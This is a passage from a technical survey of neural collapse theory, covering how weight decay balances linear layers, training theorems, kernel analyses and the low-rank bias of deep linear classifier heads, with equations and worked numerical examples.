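The first term has no within-class spread, because all examples of a class have the same label. The second is small because the fit is close and $W_L^+$ cannot magnify the error much. If $W_L$ were nearly zero in some needed direction, it could not turn bounded features into one-hot scores. The third is the part of the features that $W_L$ maps to zero. It has no effect on the scores, so a good fit alone does not limit it.

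Balancedness does limit it. Since $QW_L^\top = 0$, one can subtract $W_L^\top W_L$ without changing anything:

$$\|QW_{L-1}\|_F^2 = \mathrm{Tr}\big[Q\,(W_{L-1}W_{L-1}^\top - W_L^\top W_L)\big] \le n_{L-1}\,\epsilon_2,$$

where $n_{L-1}$ is the number of neurons in layer $L-1$. A balanced $W_{L-1}$ therefore produces almost no output in the directions that $W_L$ maps to zero.

For example, suppose layer $L-1$ has two neurons and $W_L = (1, 0)$, so that only the first neuron affects the score. Exact balance requires $W_{L-1}W_{L-1}^\top = \mathrm{diag}(1, 0)$. The weights into the second neuron are then all zero, so it outputs zero for every input. With an imbalance of 0.01, those weights can have squared length 0.01, so an input of length 1 can produce an output of up to 0.1. The permitted spread in the outputs grows like $\sqrt{\epsilon_2}$, and their variance like $\epsilon_2$.

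The full bound is

$$\mathrm{NC1} \le \frac{r^4}{N}\left(\frac{\sqrt{n_{L-1}\epsilon_2} + \epsilon_1/(s-\epsilon_1)}{\sqrt{1-1/K} - 2\epsilon_1/\sqrt N}\right)^2,$$

where $s$ is the smallest singular value of $Y$, equal to $\sqrt n$ when every class has $n$ examples. For small errors, NC1 is of order $(\epsilon_1+\sqrt{\epsilon_2})^2$. NC1 here is the ratio of traces.

The argument works only if $W_{L-1}$ acts directly on the features. If an activation function followed it, the third term would become $Q\,\sigma(W_{L-1}Z_{L-2})$, and a small $QW_{L-1}$ would no longer make that term small. If the head has more than two linear layers and the balance is exact, one can repeat the argument layer by layer back to the output of the first linear layer.

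### How weight decay balances the layers

In a linear layer $\ell$, let $T_\ell$ be the gradient of the squared error without the penalty. Gradient flow with weight decay is

$$\frac{dW_\ell}{dt} = -T_\ell - \lambda W_\ell .$$

By the chain rule, $T_\ell$ is the output error multiplied by the later weight matrices on one side and by the earlier layers' output on the other. Multiplying $T_\ell$ by $W_\ell^\top$ on the right therefore gives the same matrix as multiplying $T_{\ell+1}$ by $W_{\ell+1}^\top$ on the left:

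$$T_\ell W_\ell^\top = W_{\ell+1}^\top T_{\ell+1}.$$

Call this common matrix $S$. The product rule gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,W_\ell W_\ell^\top = -(S+S^\top) - 2\lambda W_\ell W_\ell^\top,$$

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,W_{\ell+1}^\top W_{\ell+1} = -(S+S^\top) - 2\lambda W_{\ell+1}^\top W_{\ell+1}.$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second removes $S$. The imbalance $D = W_{\ell+1}^\top W_{\ell+1} - W_\ell W_\ell^\top$ obeys

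$$\frac{dD}{dt} = -2\lambda D, \qquad D(t) = e^{-2\lambda t}D(0).$$

The decay rate of the imbalance does not depend on the data, the labels or the current loss, so it stays the same throughout training. The cancellation depends on plain gradient steps, though. Adam rescales the entries of $T_\ell$ and $T_{\ell+1}$ separately, so the two terms no longer cancel.

With $\lambda = 0.001$, reducing the imbalance a hundredfold takes

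$$t = \frac{\ln 100}{2 \times 0.001} \approx 2{,}303$$

units of time. At a step size of 0.001 this is about 2.3 million steps. The permitted within-class spread grows like the square root of the imbalance, so over the same period it falls only tenfold. In the UFM, spread that the classifier maps to zero also falls tenfold in time $\ln 10/\lambda$, which is again about 2,303. Weight decay on the second-to-last matrix thus does the work of the UFM's penalty on free features, and at the same rate.

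Actual steps add an error. One step of gradient descent gives

$$D_{\text{next}} = (1-\eta\lambda)^2 D + \eta^2\left(T_{\ell+1}^\top T_{\ell+1} - T_\ell T_\ell^\top\right).$$

The last term can stop the decay at a level roughly proportional to $\eta/\lambda$. Measurements by Jacot and colleagues are consistent with this. They trained fully connected networks on MNIST and a ResNet20 with extra layers on CIFAR10 for 5,000 to 10,000 epochs, and cut the learning rate tenfold 80 per cent of the way through. The imbalance between linear layers fell exponentially and levelled off. After the cut it fell again, but more slowly per step, as expected when $\eta\lambda$ is ten times smaller. Layers with activation functions between them levelled off at a much larger imbalance.

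### Fitting first, balancing later

The training theorem combines this decay with a proof that the network fits its labels. In the first phase, the loss without the penalty, $C_0$, satisfies a Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality near the starting weights:

$$\|\nabla C_0\|^2 \ge \frac{\alpha}{2}\,C_0, \qquad \alpha > 0.$$

The gradient can then vanish only where the loss is zero, so the region contains no saddles or poor local minima. With the penalty included, the inequality holds down to a floor $\lambda m$, where $m$ depends mainly on the size of the starting weights. Under gradient flow,

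$$\frac{dC_\lambda}{dt} \le -\frac{\alpha}{4}\,(C_\lambda - \lambda m).$$

The loss therefore falls exponentially and is at most $2\lambda m$ after a time of order $\log(1/\lambda)$. To show that the weights stay inside the region where the inequality holds, the proof bounds the total distance they travel by $8\sqrt{C_\lambda(\theta_0)/\alpha}$, where $\theta_0$ is the starting weights.

From then on, the loss cannot rise if the steps are small enough, which is enough to meet two of the three conditions. A total loss of at most $\epsilon_1^2$ keeps the fit within $\sqrt2\,\epsilon_1$. It also keeps the length of the whole weight vector below $\epsilon_1\sqrt{2/\lambda}$, and this bound stays constant as $\epsilon_1$ shrinks because the theorem sets $\lambda$ proportional to $\epsilon_1^2$. The third condition, balance, is met in the second phase, when the imbalance decays below $\epsilon_2$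 in a time of order $(1/\lambda)\log(1/\epsilon_2)$. The proof guarantees only half the decay rate of $2\lambda$, because it uses the other half to absorb the error from finite steps.

The two phases are far apart when weight decay is weak. Lowering $\lambda$ from 0.001 to 0.0001 raises $\log(1/\lambda)$ only from 6.9 to 9.2, but the time needed to reduce the imbalance a hundredfold rises from 2,303 to 23,026. A network can therefore fit its training labels long before the theorem guarantees collapse, which resembles the terminal phase that Papyan, Han and Donoho observed.

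The theorem guarantees an NC1 of order $\delta$ only if $\epsilon_1^2$, $\epsilon_2$, $\lambda$ and $\eta$ all shrink in proportion to $\delta$. The number of steps then grows like $\delta^{-2}\log(1/\delta)$, so a guarantee ten times tighter takes more than a hundred times as many steps.

### What the assumptions cost

| Assumption | Purpose in the proof | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The first layer has at least $N$ neurons | The first hidden features of the $N$ examples are linearly independent, so the second layer can correct each example's scores separately | At least 50,000 neurons for CIFAR10, with about 154 million weights in the first matrix alone |
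| From the second layer on, no layer is wider than the one before | Output errors reach the second layer without vanishing on the way back | No narrow layer followed by a wider one |
| The activation is smooth, with slope between some $\gamma > 0$ and 1 | Errors also pass back through the activations, and the gradient changes gradually | ReLU, whose slope is zero for negative inputs, does not qualify |
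| Squared error | Bounded weights can nearly reproduce the one-hot labels | The theorem does not cover cross-entropy, which the 2020 measurements used |
| Special starting weights | The loss becomes small before the weights leave the favourable region | A small second matrix and large other matrices, or a very wide first layer |
| Very small steps, with the gradient computed on all examples | Descent stays close to gradient flow | Far more steps than any practical run, and no SGD |
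| Two linear layers at the end | Balance limits the features directly | Standard classifiers have one |

The width, activation and initialisation assumptions are used only in the first phase. Jacot and colleagues note that any other proof that gradient descent reaches a small loss could replace them, and that such proofs exist for deep ReLU networks, though with stricter width requirements. LeCun initialisation, a standard scheme that draws each weight with variance one over the number of inputs to its layer, satisfies the initialisation condition when the width of the first layer is of order $N$. The activation condition allows close approximations to ReLU, such as a leaky ReLU (one with a small positive slope for negative inputs) smoothed by a Gaussian. But the constant $\alpha$ contains the factor $\gamma^{L-2}$, which is $10^{-7}$ for nine layers and $\gamma = 0.1$, so the guarantee can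 allow an extremely long first phase unless large starting weights compensate.

The step size is the least realistic part. One of the theorem's upper limits on $\eta$ is

$$q^{\,L_1+L}\cdot\frac{\epsilon_2}{4\|X\|^2}, \qquad q = \frac{\lambda}{2\epsilon_1^2},$$

where $L_1$ is the number of nonlinear layers and $\|X\|$ is the operator norm of the matrix of inputs. The theorem's limit on $\lambda$ makes $q$ smaller than 1/36 whenever the starting weight vector has length at least 1. One of the MNIST networks in the experiments had five nonlinear and four linear layers, so the exponent is 14 and the first factor is below $2\times10^{-22}$. The actual learning rate was 0.001. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why that run collapsed, although its mechanism, the balancing of linear layers, did appear there. Jacot and colleagues trace the problem to the second phase, where they have little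 control over the path of the weights. The first phase is stable with steps of order $1/L$, where $L$ is the total number of layers, and they hope that a finer analysis will allow similar steps in the second.

Collapse may also not require two linear layers, since ordinary networks with one linear layer collapse in experiments. The assumption could be needed only for this proof technique.

### A guarantee for NC1 only

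The training theorem does not establish NC2 or NC3. It shows that $Z_{L-1}$ is close to $W_L^+ Y$, so the mean of class $k$ is close to column $k$ of $W_L^+$. Those columns must be linearly independent, because the network could not otherwise reproduce $K$ different one-hot labels, but they need not be perpendicular or equally long. For example, two classes could have no within-class spread and means 10 degrees apart, one twice as long as the other, and a suitable $W_L$ would still map those means to the correct labels. To obtain NC2 and NC3, Jacot and colleagues need a further condition on how evenly the linear head scales different directions, which depends on the head's depth.

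The theorem guarantees a small NC1 at layer $L-1$ after enough steps, but it doesn't constrain when any other layer collapses.

### A nearly vanishing gradient can replace balance

Wu and Mondelli reached NC1 without balanced layers. Their three-layer network has a first layer of unlimited width, a second layer of fixed width and a linear classifier $W$. The features are an average over first-layer neurons,

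$$h(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[a\,\sigma(u^\top x)\right],$$

where $u$ holds a neuron's input weights and $a$ its output weights. This is a mean-field model: it follows the distribution of $(a, u)$ over all neurons instead of each neuron separately. Training is gradient flow on squared error with weight decay and a small amount of random noise in the first two layers.

If the gradient with respect to $a$ is nearly zero, its weight decay and loss terms must cancel for each neuron, apart from noise. The loss term always lies in the span of the rows of $W$, because errors reach $a$ only through $W$. So $a$ also lies in that span, apart from noise, and the features have no component that $W$ maps to zero. They are close to a constant multiple of $W^+Y$, as in the proof for balanced layers.

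The noise prevents balance. When the noise level and both weight decay coefficients are equal, every stationary point satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[aa^\top] - W^\top W = I,$$

so the imbalance is as large as the identity matrix however weak the noise is. The features still collapse, because the noise in $a$ averages out over infinitely many neurons and contributes nothing to $h$.

Two experiments support the point that balance is sufficient but not necessary. The first used MNIST digits regrouped into three classes, and the second used three groups of CIFAR-100 classes, with features from a pretrained ResNet50 as inputs. Wu and Mondelli measured imbalance relative to the size of the second layer's weights, after the best rescaling, so that 0 means perfect balance. In four runs of each experiment, the imbalance ended between 0.59 and 0.85 on MNIST and between 0.28 and 0.54 on CIFAR-100, while NC1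 fell to low values in both. The MNIST result is somewhat contrived, because they froze the last layer at its starting values to produce an imbalance.

In this model the loss becomes small within a time of order $1/\lambda$, but the proof gives no explicit time by which the gradient is small enough for collapse. It also requires smooth, bounded activations such as tanh. Both this proof and the one by Jacot and colleagues rely on a first phase in which the loss becomes small before the weights leave a region around their starting values, but this proof does not need the layers to balance afterwards.

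### Small starting weights can replace weight decay

Collapse can also occur without weight decay. Min, Zhu and Vidal (2025), in *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks*, proved this for two-layer ReLU networks trained by gradient flow with logistic or cross-entropy loss and no penalty. They assumed that the data are orthogonally separable, meaning that two inputs have a positive inner product if they share a class and a negative one if they don't. They also assumed very small starting weights, with each neuron's input and output weight vectors equal in norm. Gradient flow preserves that equality, so the proof assumes from the start a form of the balance that weight decay would otherwise have to create.

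While the weights are still tiny, their directions change much faster than their lengths. Each neuron's input weights turn towards the mean of one class, or the neuron becomes inactive for all the data. A neuron aligned with one class gives zero output for every other class, because those inputs have negative inner products with its weights. Different classes therefore share no active neurons, so their features are perpendicular. From then on, the loss splits into one problem per class, each equivalent to training a two-layer linear network on that class alone. The weights in each problem grow without limit, and their direction approaches a rank-one matrix.

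The features of each class end up on a single ray rather than at a single point, which is weaker than NC1 as the 2020 paper defined it. An example $x$ in class $k$ has features proportional to $\langle u_k, x\rangle\,\phi_k$, where $u_k$ is the direction that gives the class its largest margin and $\phi_k$ is the same for all examples in the class. If two inputs have components 1 and 3 along $u_k$, the second input's feature vector is three times as long as the first's, and further training does not remove the difference. Rescaling every feature vector to the same length would complete the collapse. Min and colleagues found that adding RMSNorm, a layer that does this rescaling, before the classifier of a modified ResNet18 made features align much more closely within each class on MNIST and CIFAR10.

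The result establishes more about the arrangement of classes than the training theorem of Jacot and colleagues does. The class means are perpendicular, and the classifier's rows form a simplex ETF if all classes have equal margins.

The price is the data assumption. With more than two classes, the proof needs

$$\rho^2 < (2K-3)\,\mu_d\,\mu_s^2,$$

where $\rho$ is the length of the longest input divided by that of the shortest, $\mu_s$ is a lower bound on cosines within a class, and $-\mu_d$ is an upper bound on cosines between classes. Three classes can be at most as far apart as the corners of an equilateral triangle, so $\mu_d$ is at most 1/2. Even with equally long inputs, the cosine between any two examples of a class must then exceed 0.81. Few natural image classes are so uniform. The multi-class proof also requires every neuron to start out fairly well aligned with one class.

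The prediction can hold for simple data that do not meet these conditions exactly. Min and colleagues trained a two-layer network on the MNIST digits 0, 1 and 2, which are roughly orthogonally separable once the mean image is subtracted. Three principal components reproduced the trained features with a relative error of about 0.2 per cent, compared with about 61 per cent for the raw images.

### Features that barely move do not collapse

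All three proofs depend on training that changes the features substantially. In a very wide network with the usual scaling and a small learning rate, each weight may need to move only slightly to fit the labels. The network then behaves like a linear model on fixed features, which is called the lazy regime. Two kernels, or functions that give the inner product of two inputs' features, describe this limit. The neural network Gaussian process kernel (NNGP) describes the hidden features at initialisation. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) describes training, and its features are the gradients of the network's output with respect to its weights.

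When NC1 is defined as a ratio of traces, it depends only on inner products, so one can compute it directly from a kernel. Kothapalli and Tirer (2024), in *Can Kernel Methods Explain How the Data Affects Neural Collapse?*, computed it for networks with one hidden layer and two Gaussian classes of one-dimensional inputs, one on each side of zero. For ReLU and many examples, they proved that the NTK has the same expected NC1 as the NNGP. Both kernels are proportional to the product of the two inputs when the inputs have the same sign, and both are zero when the signs differ. The kernels therefore differ only by a constant factor, which cancels in the ratio.

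Experiments with up to 128 input dimensions gave no better result. With ReLU, the initial kernel's NC1 stayed almost constant as the dimension grew, while the NTK's rose. With Erf, a smooth S-shaped activation, both rose at similar rates. The choice of activation made more difference than the choice of kernel. In one dimension, NC1 was about 0.11 for ReLU and 0.008 for Erf.

In the infinite-width limit, training leaves both the NTK, which describes gradients, and the kernel of the last hidden layer's activations unchanged. Neural collapse concerns those activations, and measuring them directly leads to the same conclusion.

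This doesn't contradict the theorem of Jacot and colleagues, whose first phase uses the same tools as the theory of the NTK. In that phase, the network learns to fit the labels well in about $1/\eta$ steps. Weight decay takes about $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps to have an effect, and during those steps the weight matrices lose rank and the features change. The lazy picture therefore holds only in the first phase, and a wide network may show little collapse if training stops once it fits its labels.

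Kothapalli and Tirer also tried a kernel that adapts to the training data and depends on the width of the hidden layer. At 2,000 neurons, it stayed close to the NNGP. At 500 neurons, where the features can move further, it gave noticeably lower NC1 for inputs with at least 8 dimensions and at least 512 examples, in line with a trained network of that width. When the two classes overlapped, the kernel's NC1 was reasonably close to the trained network's up to 32 dimensions. At 64 and 128 dimensions, the network's NC1 was almost twice as high as the kernel predicted.

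## The case that depth steers gradient descent to lower-rank solutions

Balanced layers can remove within-class spread, but they do not determine how the class means are arranged. In *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, Garrod and colleagues argue that a deep linear head favours arrangements that satisfy NC1 but not NC2. Each class still shrinks to a point, but the $K$ points span fewer than the $K-1$ dimensions that a simplex ETF needs. Earlier studies had found a similar preference in models with weight decay and attributed it to the decay. Garrod and colleagues removed weight decay, so any remaining preference must come from depth and gradient descent.

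### A margin problem with L+1 matrices

Their model is the deep UFM with cross-entropy loss, no activation functions in the head and at least $K$ neurons in each layer. The scores, or logits, are

$$Z = W_L W_{L-1}\cdots W_1 H_1 .$$

Here $L$ counts only the weight matrices after the free features. Training also adjusts the features $H_1$, so the product contains $L+1$ trainable matrices. The ordinary UFM has $L=1$ and therefore two trainable matrices.

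As in that model, the weights grow without limit, and only their direction can converge. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved a general result for networks whose output scales as a fixed power of the weights. Applied to the deep UFM, it shows that once the total loss falls below $\log 2$, the direction of gradient flow approaches KKT points of the problem

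$$\min\ \|H_1\|_F^2 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\|W_\ell\|_F^2$$

subject to every correct score exceeding every other score by at least 1. The best solution achieves the required margin with the smallest weights.

Many sets of matrices produce the same logits. The cheapest set has total cost

$$(L+1)\sum_i \sigma_i^{2/(L+1)},$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the non-zero singular values of $Z$. With $L=1$ the exponent is 1, and the cost depends on the sum of the singular values. As $L$ grows, the exponent approaches zero and every non-zero singular value costs nearly the same, whatever its size. A few large singular values then become cheaper than many small ones.

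To show that collapse can lose, Garrod and colleagues compared it with an arrangement called the cross-polytope. For even $K$, this puts the classes in pairs. The two classes of a pair sit at opposite points on one axis, and different pairs use perpendicular axes, so the arrangement needs only $K/2$ dimensions. With one example per class and a margin of 1, collapse has $K-1$ singular values equal to 1, while the cross-polytope has $K/2$ singular values equal to 2. The costs per matrix are therefore

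$$K-1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac K2\cdot 2^{2/(L+1)} .$$

For $L=1$, the cross-polytope has an objective value of $K$, slightly more than the $K-1$ of collapse. For $L=2$ its value is about $0.79K$, which is less than $K-1$ from six classes upwards. For $L=3$ it is about $0.71K$, which is less than $K-1$ from four classes upwards. Garrod and colleagues used this comparison, with a variant for odd $K$, to prove that collapse is not the global optimum when $L=2$ and $K\ge6$, or when $L\ge3$ and $K\ge4$. The result holds for any number of examples per class. Garrod and Keating (2024) had derived the same thresholds with weight decay in *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias*.

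With four classes, the cross-polytope is the square that Ji and colleagues showed to be unstable at $L=1$. At $L=3$ the square needs a squared norm of 2.83 per matrix and the tetrahedron needs 3, so the square is now the better solution.

For ten classes with one example each, the cost formula gives these values per matrix. The last column is for ten class means spaced evenly around a circle.

| $L$ | Collapse (9 dimensions) | Cross-polytope (5 dimensions) | Circle (2 dimensions) |
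|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 10 | 52.4 |
| 2 | 9 | 7.9 | 17.6 |
| 3 | 9 | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| 4 | 9 | 6.6 | 7.4 |
| 5 | 9 | 6.3 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 9 | 5.7 | 3.6 |

The cross-polytope is cheaper than collapse from $L=2$, and the circle is the cheapest of the three from $L=5$.

Collapse nevertheless remains a local optimum at every depth. In the collapsed solution, the correct class's score exceeds every other score by exactly 1. Any small change to the scores that satisfies the constraints either widens some of these gaps or adds the same amount to all of an example's scores, and both raise the objective.

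This conclusion is weaker than the one for $L=1$, where collapse is the only stable solution. A deeper head has several stable solutions, and the theorem does not determine which one gradient descent reaches.

### Fewer directions, larger logits

The advantage of low rank comes from repeated multiplication. Suppose each matrix has Frobenius norm 1 and $r$ equal nonzero singular values, so each singular value is $1/\sqrt r$. In balanced layers the singular directions line up, so the singular values multiply, and the product of $L+1$ matrices has $r$ singular values of size $r^{-(L+1)/2}$. The Frobenius norm of the product is therefore $r^{-L/2}$, which shrinks as the rank $r$ grows.

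Collapse has $r=K-1$. At equal weight norm, its logits are therefore smaller than those of a rank-$r$ solution by the factor

$$\left(\frac{K-1}{r}\right)^{-L/2}.$$

With ten classes, $r=2$ and $L=4$, the norm of the logits is $9^{-2}=1/81$ for collapse and $2^{-2}=1/4$ for the rank-two solution. The first norm is $4/81$, or about 1/20, of the second.

The margin depends on the direction of the logits as well as their size. For logits of equal norm, collapse has the largest margin possible, about 12 times the circle's with ten classes. At $L=3$, the circle's logits are only 9.5 times larger than those of collapse, so collapse still has the larger margin. At $L=4$, they are about 20 times larger, so the circle's margin is about 1.6 times that of collapse. Each extra matrix multiplies the circle's advantage in norm by $\sqrt{4.5}\approx2.1$ while its disadvantage in direction stays fixed, so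 the circle must have the larger margin once the head is deep enough.

Garrod and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with four classes and $L=3$. Collapse arranges the classes as a tetrahedron, about 109 degrees apart, while the square separates neighbours by only 90 degrees. But when all matrices have norm 1, the smallest margin is 1/8 for the square and 1/9 for the tetrahedron, because the square's vectors are longer. Garrod and colleagues describe this as giving up discrimination for confidence. Longer logit vectors push the predicted probabilities closer to 0 and 1, which lowers the training loss even though the classes point in less distinct directions.

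In simulations of the deep UFM, the average effective rank of the logits at the end of training fell as depth rose, as expected. Garrod and colleagues trained the model with ten classes, five examples per class and 100 neurons per layer, from five random starts at each depth. The effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of the singular values after rescaling them to sum to 1. It equals $r$ when $r$ singular values are equal and the rest are zero. Individual runs could differ widely: at $L=3$, one ended with an effective rank of 8.9, close to the 9 of full collapse, and another with 4.3.

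### Circles and other softmax codes

In the limit of infinite depth, the penalty per matrix is the rank of $Z$, so the best solution uses as few dimensions as possible. One dimension is too few for more than two classes, because each score would be a fixed number for the class times a number for the example, and the highest score would always go to the class with the largest or smallest fixed number. Two dimensions are enough for any number of classes, because the class vectors can be placed around a circle so that each class scores highest for examples that point in its direction.

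Among rank-two solutions, the cost then depends on the product of the two singular values. If two classes are close together, all the vectors must be longer to preserve the margin, which raises the product. Even spacing limits this by making the smallest gap as wide as possible. Garrod and colleagues proved that, at the optimum, the class means form a regular polygon with $K$ corners.

The proof compares only solutions that satisfy NC1, have features of equal length, and have a positive semi-definite $K\times K$ matrix of class scores. Such a matrix can be written as $X^\top X$, with the same vectors serving as class means and classifier rows. The theorem therefore assumes NC1 and a form of NC3, and replaces only NC2. It does not give a depth at which the circle becomes optimal among all arrangements.

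This polygon had already appeared in work on networks with too few feature dimensions. Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes*, studied classifiers with more classes than a simplex ETF can accommodate, such as language models, which treat every item in a large vocabulary as a class. They defined a softmax code as a set of $K$ points on the unit sphere in $d$ dimensions that maximises

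$$\min_k\ \mathrm{dist}\big(w_k,\ \mathrm{conv}\{w_j : j\ne k\}\big).$$

Here conv is the convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains the other points. The aim is to keep each class far from all mixtures of the others. The solution is the simplex ETF when $d\ge K-1$ and the regular polygon when $d=2$. Jiang and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on the 100 classes of CIFAR100 with only 10 feature dimensions, fixing features and classifier rows at length 1. The classifier approached a softmax code when they scaled up the scores enough before the softmax. The features in the deep UFM have enough dimensions for the simplex ETF, but depth can favour the arrangement that a narrow network would have to use.

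The cross-polytope is also a softmax code. Alcala, Andreeva and colleagues (2026), in *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime*, worked out all softmax codes for $d+2\le K\le 2d$. They are exactly the arrangements in which no two vectors are less than 90 degrees apart, and in all of them each point is at distance 1 from the convex hull of the others. For ten classes, this covers every dimension from five to eight. Going from eight dimensions to five therefore doesn't reduce separation by this measure, while each dimension removed is an advantage under the norm argument. The distance is 1.11 for the simplex ETF in nine dimensions and 0.19 for the circle.

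Softmax codes are not always unique, so knowing the rank is not enough to predict the geometry. Six classes in four dimensions can form a tetrahedron plus a perpendicular pair of opposite points, or two equilateral triangles in perpendicular planes. Alcala and colleagues showed that cross-entropy is lower for the tetrahedron and pair when the scores are scaled up by a large factor, and lower for the two triangles when they are scaled up by a small one.

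Garrod and colleagues tested the connection in two ways. At $L=10$, for each number of classes $K$, they collected five runs that ended at rank two. In all of them, the angles between neighbouring class vectors were close to $360/K$ degrees. At $L=4$, runs that ended at a given rank $r$ had almost the same margin, after rescaling, as one-layer models with only $r$ feature dimensions. This supports the idea that softmax codes are also the low-rank optima at finite depth, but similar margins do not prove that the arrangements are the same. Both tests used a small weight decay of 0.001 for the first 200,000 epochs to help the runs converge, then none for the next 100,000. They are good evidence about which arrangements are stable without weight decay, but weaker evidence that depth alone leads training to them.

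Neither NC1 nor the condition number distinguishes the circle or the cross-polytope from collapse. In a balanced linear head, the same low-rank arrangement appears in every layer's features.

### Small differences grow early in training

An optimum of the margin problem matters only if training can reach it. To follow the training path, Garrod and colleagues used the Hadamard starting points from their one-layer analysis. From these points, the singular vectors stay fixed and only the strengths $a_1,\dots,a_{K-1}$ change. The strengths are the singular values of the logits, divided by $K\sqrt n$ to simplify the equations.

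Under balancedness, each of the $L+1$ matrices contributes the same singular value $\alpha$ to a mode, so $a=\alpha^{L+1}$. The gradient for one matrix contains the product of the others, which gives $d\alpha/dt\propto\alpha^L$. By the chain rule, $da/dt$ is then proportional to $\alpha^{L}\cdot\alpha^{L}=a^{2L/(L+1)}$. Near the origin, after rescaling time, the full equation becomes

$$\frac{da}{dt}\approx a^{2L/(L+1)}(1-a).$$

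With $L=1$ the exponent is 1, so all small strengths grow at almost the same percentage rate. The factor $1-a$ makes the rate slightly higher for smaller strengths, so the strengths become more equal. With $L>1$ the exponent is greater than 1, and larger strengths grow at a higher percentage rate. Garrod and colleagues call this a "rich-get-richer" effect.

When $L=3$, the exponent is 1.5. A strength of 0.01 then grows at $0.001\times0.99\approx0.00099$ per unit of time, or about 10 per cent of its size, while a strength of 0.04 grows at $0.008\times0.96\approx0.0077$, or about 19 per cent. When the larger reaches 0.16, the smaller is only about 0.019, and the ratio between them has risen from 4 to 8.6. With $L=1$, the smaller would be at 0.044 when the larger reached 0.16, and the ratio would have fallen to 3.6.

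As the strengths grow, the softmax begins to counteract this effect, because a mode that is already strong contributes less to the remaining errors. Suppose all strengths are close to their average $\mu$, and one exceeds it by a small fraction $\varepsilon$. Multiplication through the layers increases $\varepsilon$ at a rate proportional to $(L-1)/(L+1)$, and the softmax reduces it at a rate proportional to $\mu$. Collapse is therefore unstable until

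$$\sum_i a_i > (K-1)\,\frac{L-1}{L+1}.$$

For $K=16$ and $L=2$, the threshold is $15\times\tfrac13=5$. With $L=1$ the threshold is zero, so collapse is stable from the start. For very deep heads the threshold approaches 15.

Collapse is unstable for much of the time in which the model learns to fit its labels, because the threshold is fairly far from the origin. When 15 equal strengths sum to 5, each correct score exceeds the others by $16/3\approx5.3$, and the model already gives the correct class a probability of about 93 per cent. The cross-polytope becomes stable sooner. The analysis by Garrod and colleagues guarantees its stability once the sum exceeds $\tfrac K2\cdot\tfrac{L-1}{L+1}$, which is about 2.7 in this example.

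One simulation with $K=16$ and $L=2$ started from strengths drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and rescaled to sum to 0.001. Many of the strengths became negligible relative to the others before the logits grew large, and the model then reached a low-rank solution.

They also proved that some paths move away from collapse for ever. Suppose $K/2$ of the strengths start at $\gamma$ and the others at a smaller value $\delta$, in the pattern that matches the cross-polytope. If

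$$\frac{\gamma}{\delta} > \left(\frac{K}{K-2}\right)^{\frac{L+1}{L-1}},$$

the ratio keeps growing and the direction converges to the cross-polytope. For $K=16$, the critical ratio is about 1.49 at $L=2$ and 1.31 at $L=3$, and it approaches 1.14 as depth increases. A start with eight strengths of 0.2 and seven of 0.1 therefore never leads to collapse, even at $L=2$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from collapse, which Garrod and colleagues had shown to fall throughout training at $L=1$, grows without limit on this path.

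### Wide networks start out towards collapse

These results could suggest that deep networks should rarely collapse, yet experiments find collapse often. Garrod and colleagues offer an explanation based on width. They consider Gaussian starting weights with variance $\epsilon^2/d$, where $d$ is the number of neurons per layer. As $d$ goes to infinity and $\epsilon$ to zero, the logits start to change in the direction

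$$\frac{dZ}{dt}(0) \approx (L+1)\,\epsilon^{2L}\,\Big(I_K-\tfrac1K\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top\Big)\otimes\mathbf 1_n^\top .$$

The matrix in brackets has the geometry of the simplex ETF, and the last factor repeats each column $n$ times, once for each example in the class.

The gradient is the error in the predicted probabilities, multiplied on both sides by products of random weight matrices. At the start, the logits are close to zero, so the network gives every class a probability of about $1/K$. Subtracting these equal probabilities from the one-hot labels leaves the simplex pattern. Very wide random matrices almost preserve lengths and angles, so they barely distort this pattern. Narrow ones stretch some directions more than others, so some modes start ahead of others.

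Width therefore works against the rich-get-richer effect by making the strengths nearly equal at the start. Their equation near collapse shows how much of a small difference survives. Dividing the growth of $\varepsilon$ by the growth of $\mu$ and integrating gives

$$\varepsilon \propto \mu^{(L-1)/(L+1)}\,e^{-\mu}.$$

For $K=16$, $L=2$ and strengths that initially sum to 0.001, a small relative difference grows about twelvefold before it starts to shrink. A mode that begins 1 per cent above the average is about 12 per cent above it when collapse becomes stable, which is close enough for the model to remain near collapse. If the strengths initially differ by a factor of two or more, the formula no longer applies, and some modes can fall too far behind to recover. At $L=3$, the same small difference would grow about fiftyfold, so a deeper head needs initial strengths that are closer to equal.

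The formula also implies that starting closer to zero gives differences more time to grow. In simulations at $L=3$ from Hadamard starts, Garrod and colleagues found that larger starting strengths did lead to a higher final rank.

They tested the effect of width with ten classes, $L=3$ and random starting weights. In wider models, the initial change in the logits was closer to the simplex pattern, and so were the logits once their norm had grown tenfold. The effective rank at the end of training was also higher. The theorem covers only the first moment of training, but it is plausible that the early direction persists long enough to decide the outcome, and these simulations support that inference.

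Garrod and Keating had earlier explained the effect of width by comparing the sizes of solution sets. Many different weights produce the same logits, and the set of weights that produces a collapsed output gains dimensions faster with width than the set for a rank-$r$ output. The ratio of the two dimensions approaches $(K-1)/r$, which is 4.5 for ten classes and rank two. But a larger set of solutions is not necessarily easier to reach from a given initialization, and they presented the argument as a heuristic. The newer explanation is stronger because it analyzes the training trajectory.

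### Special starts and very long times

The theory describes the dynamics exactly only from Hadamard starts, which limit how low the rank can go. Each singular vector divides the classes into two halves, so $m$ of them can distinguish at most $2^m$ classes. With 16 classes the rank cannot fall below 4, so these paths cannot reach the rank-two circle. In simulations from Hadamard starts, the effective rank fell from 15 at $L=1$ to about 4 in deep models.

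A Hadamard start is enough to prove that collapse is unstable, because that requires only one path leading away from collapse. But a Hadamard start can't show how often ordinary starts lead to low rank, so Garrod and colleagues rely on simulations from small random weights for that. In these simulations, the singular vectors first rotate into place, and the strengths then behave much as they do from Hadamard starts.

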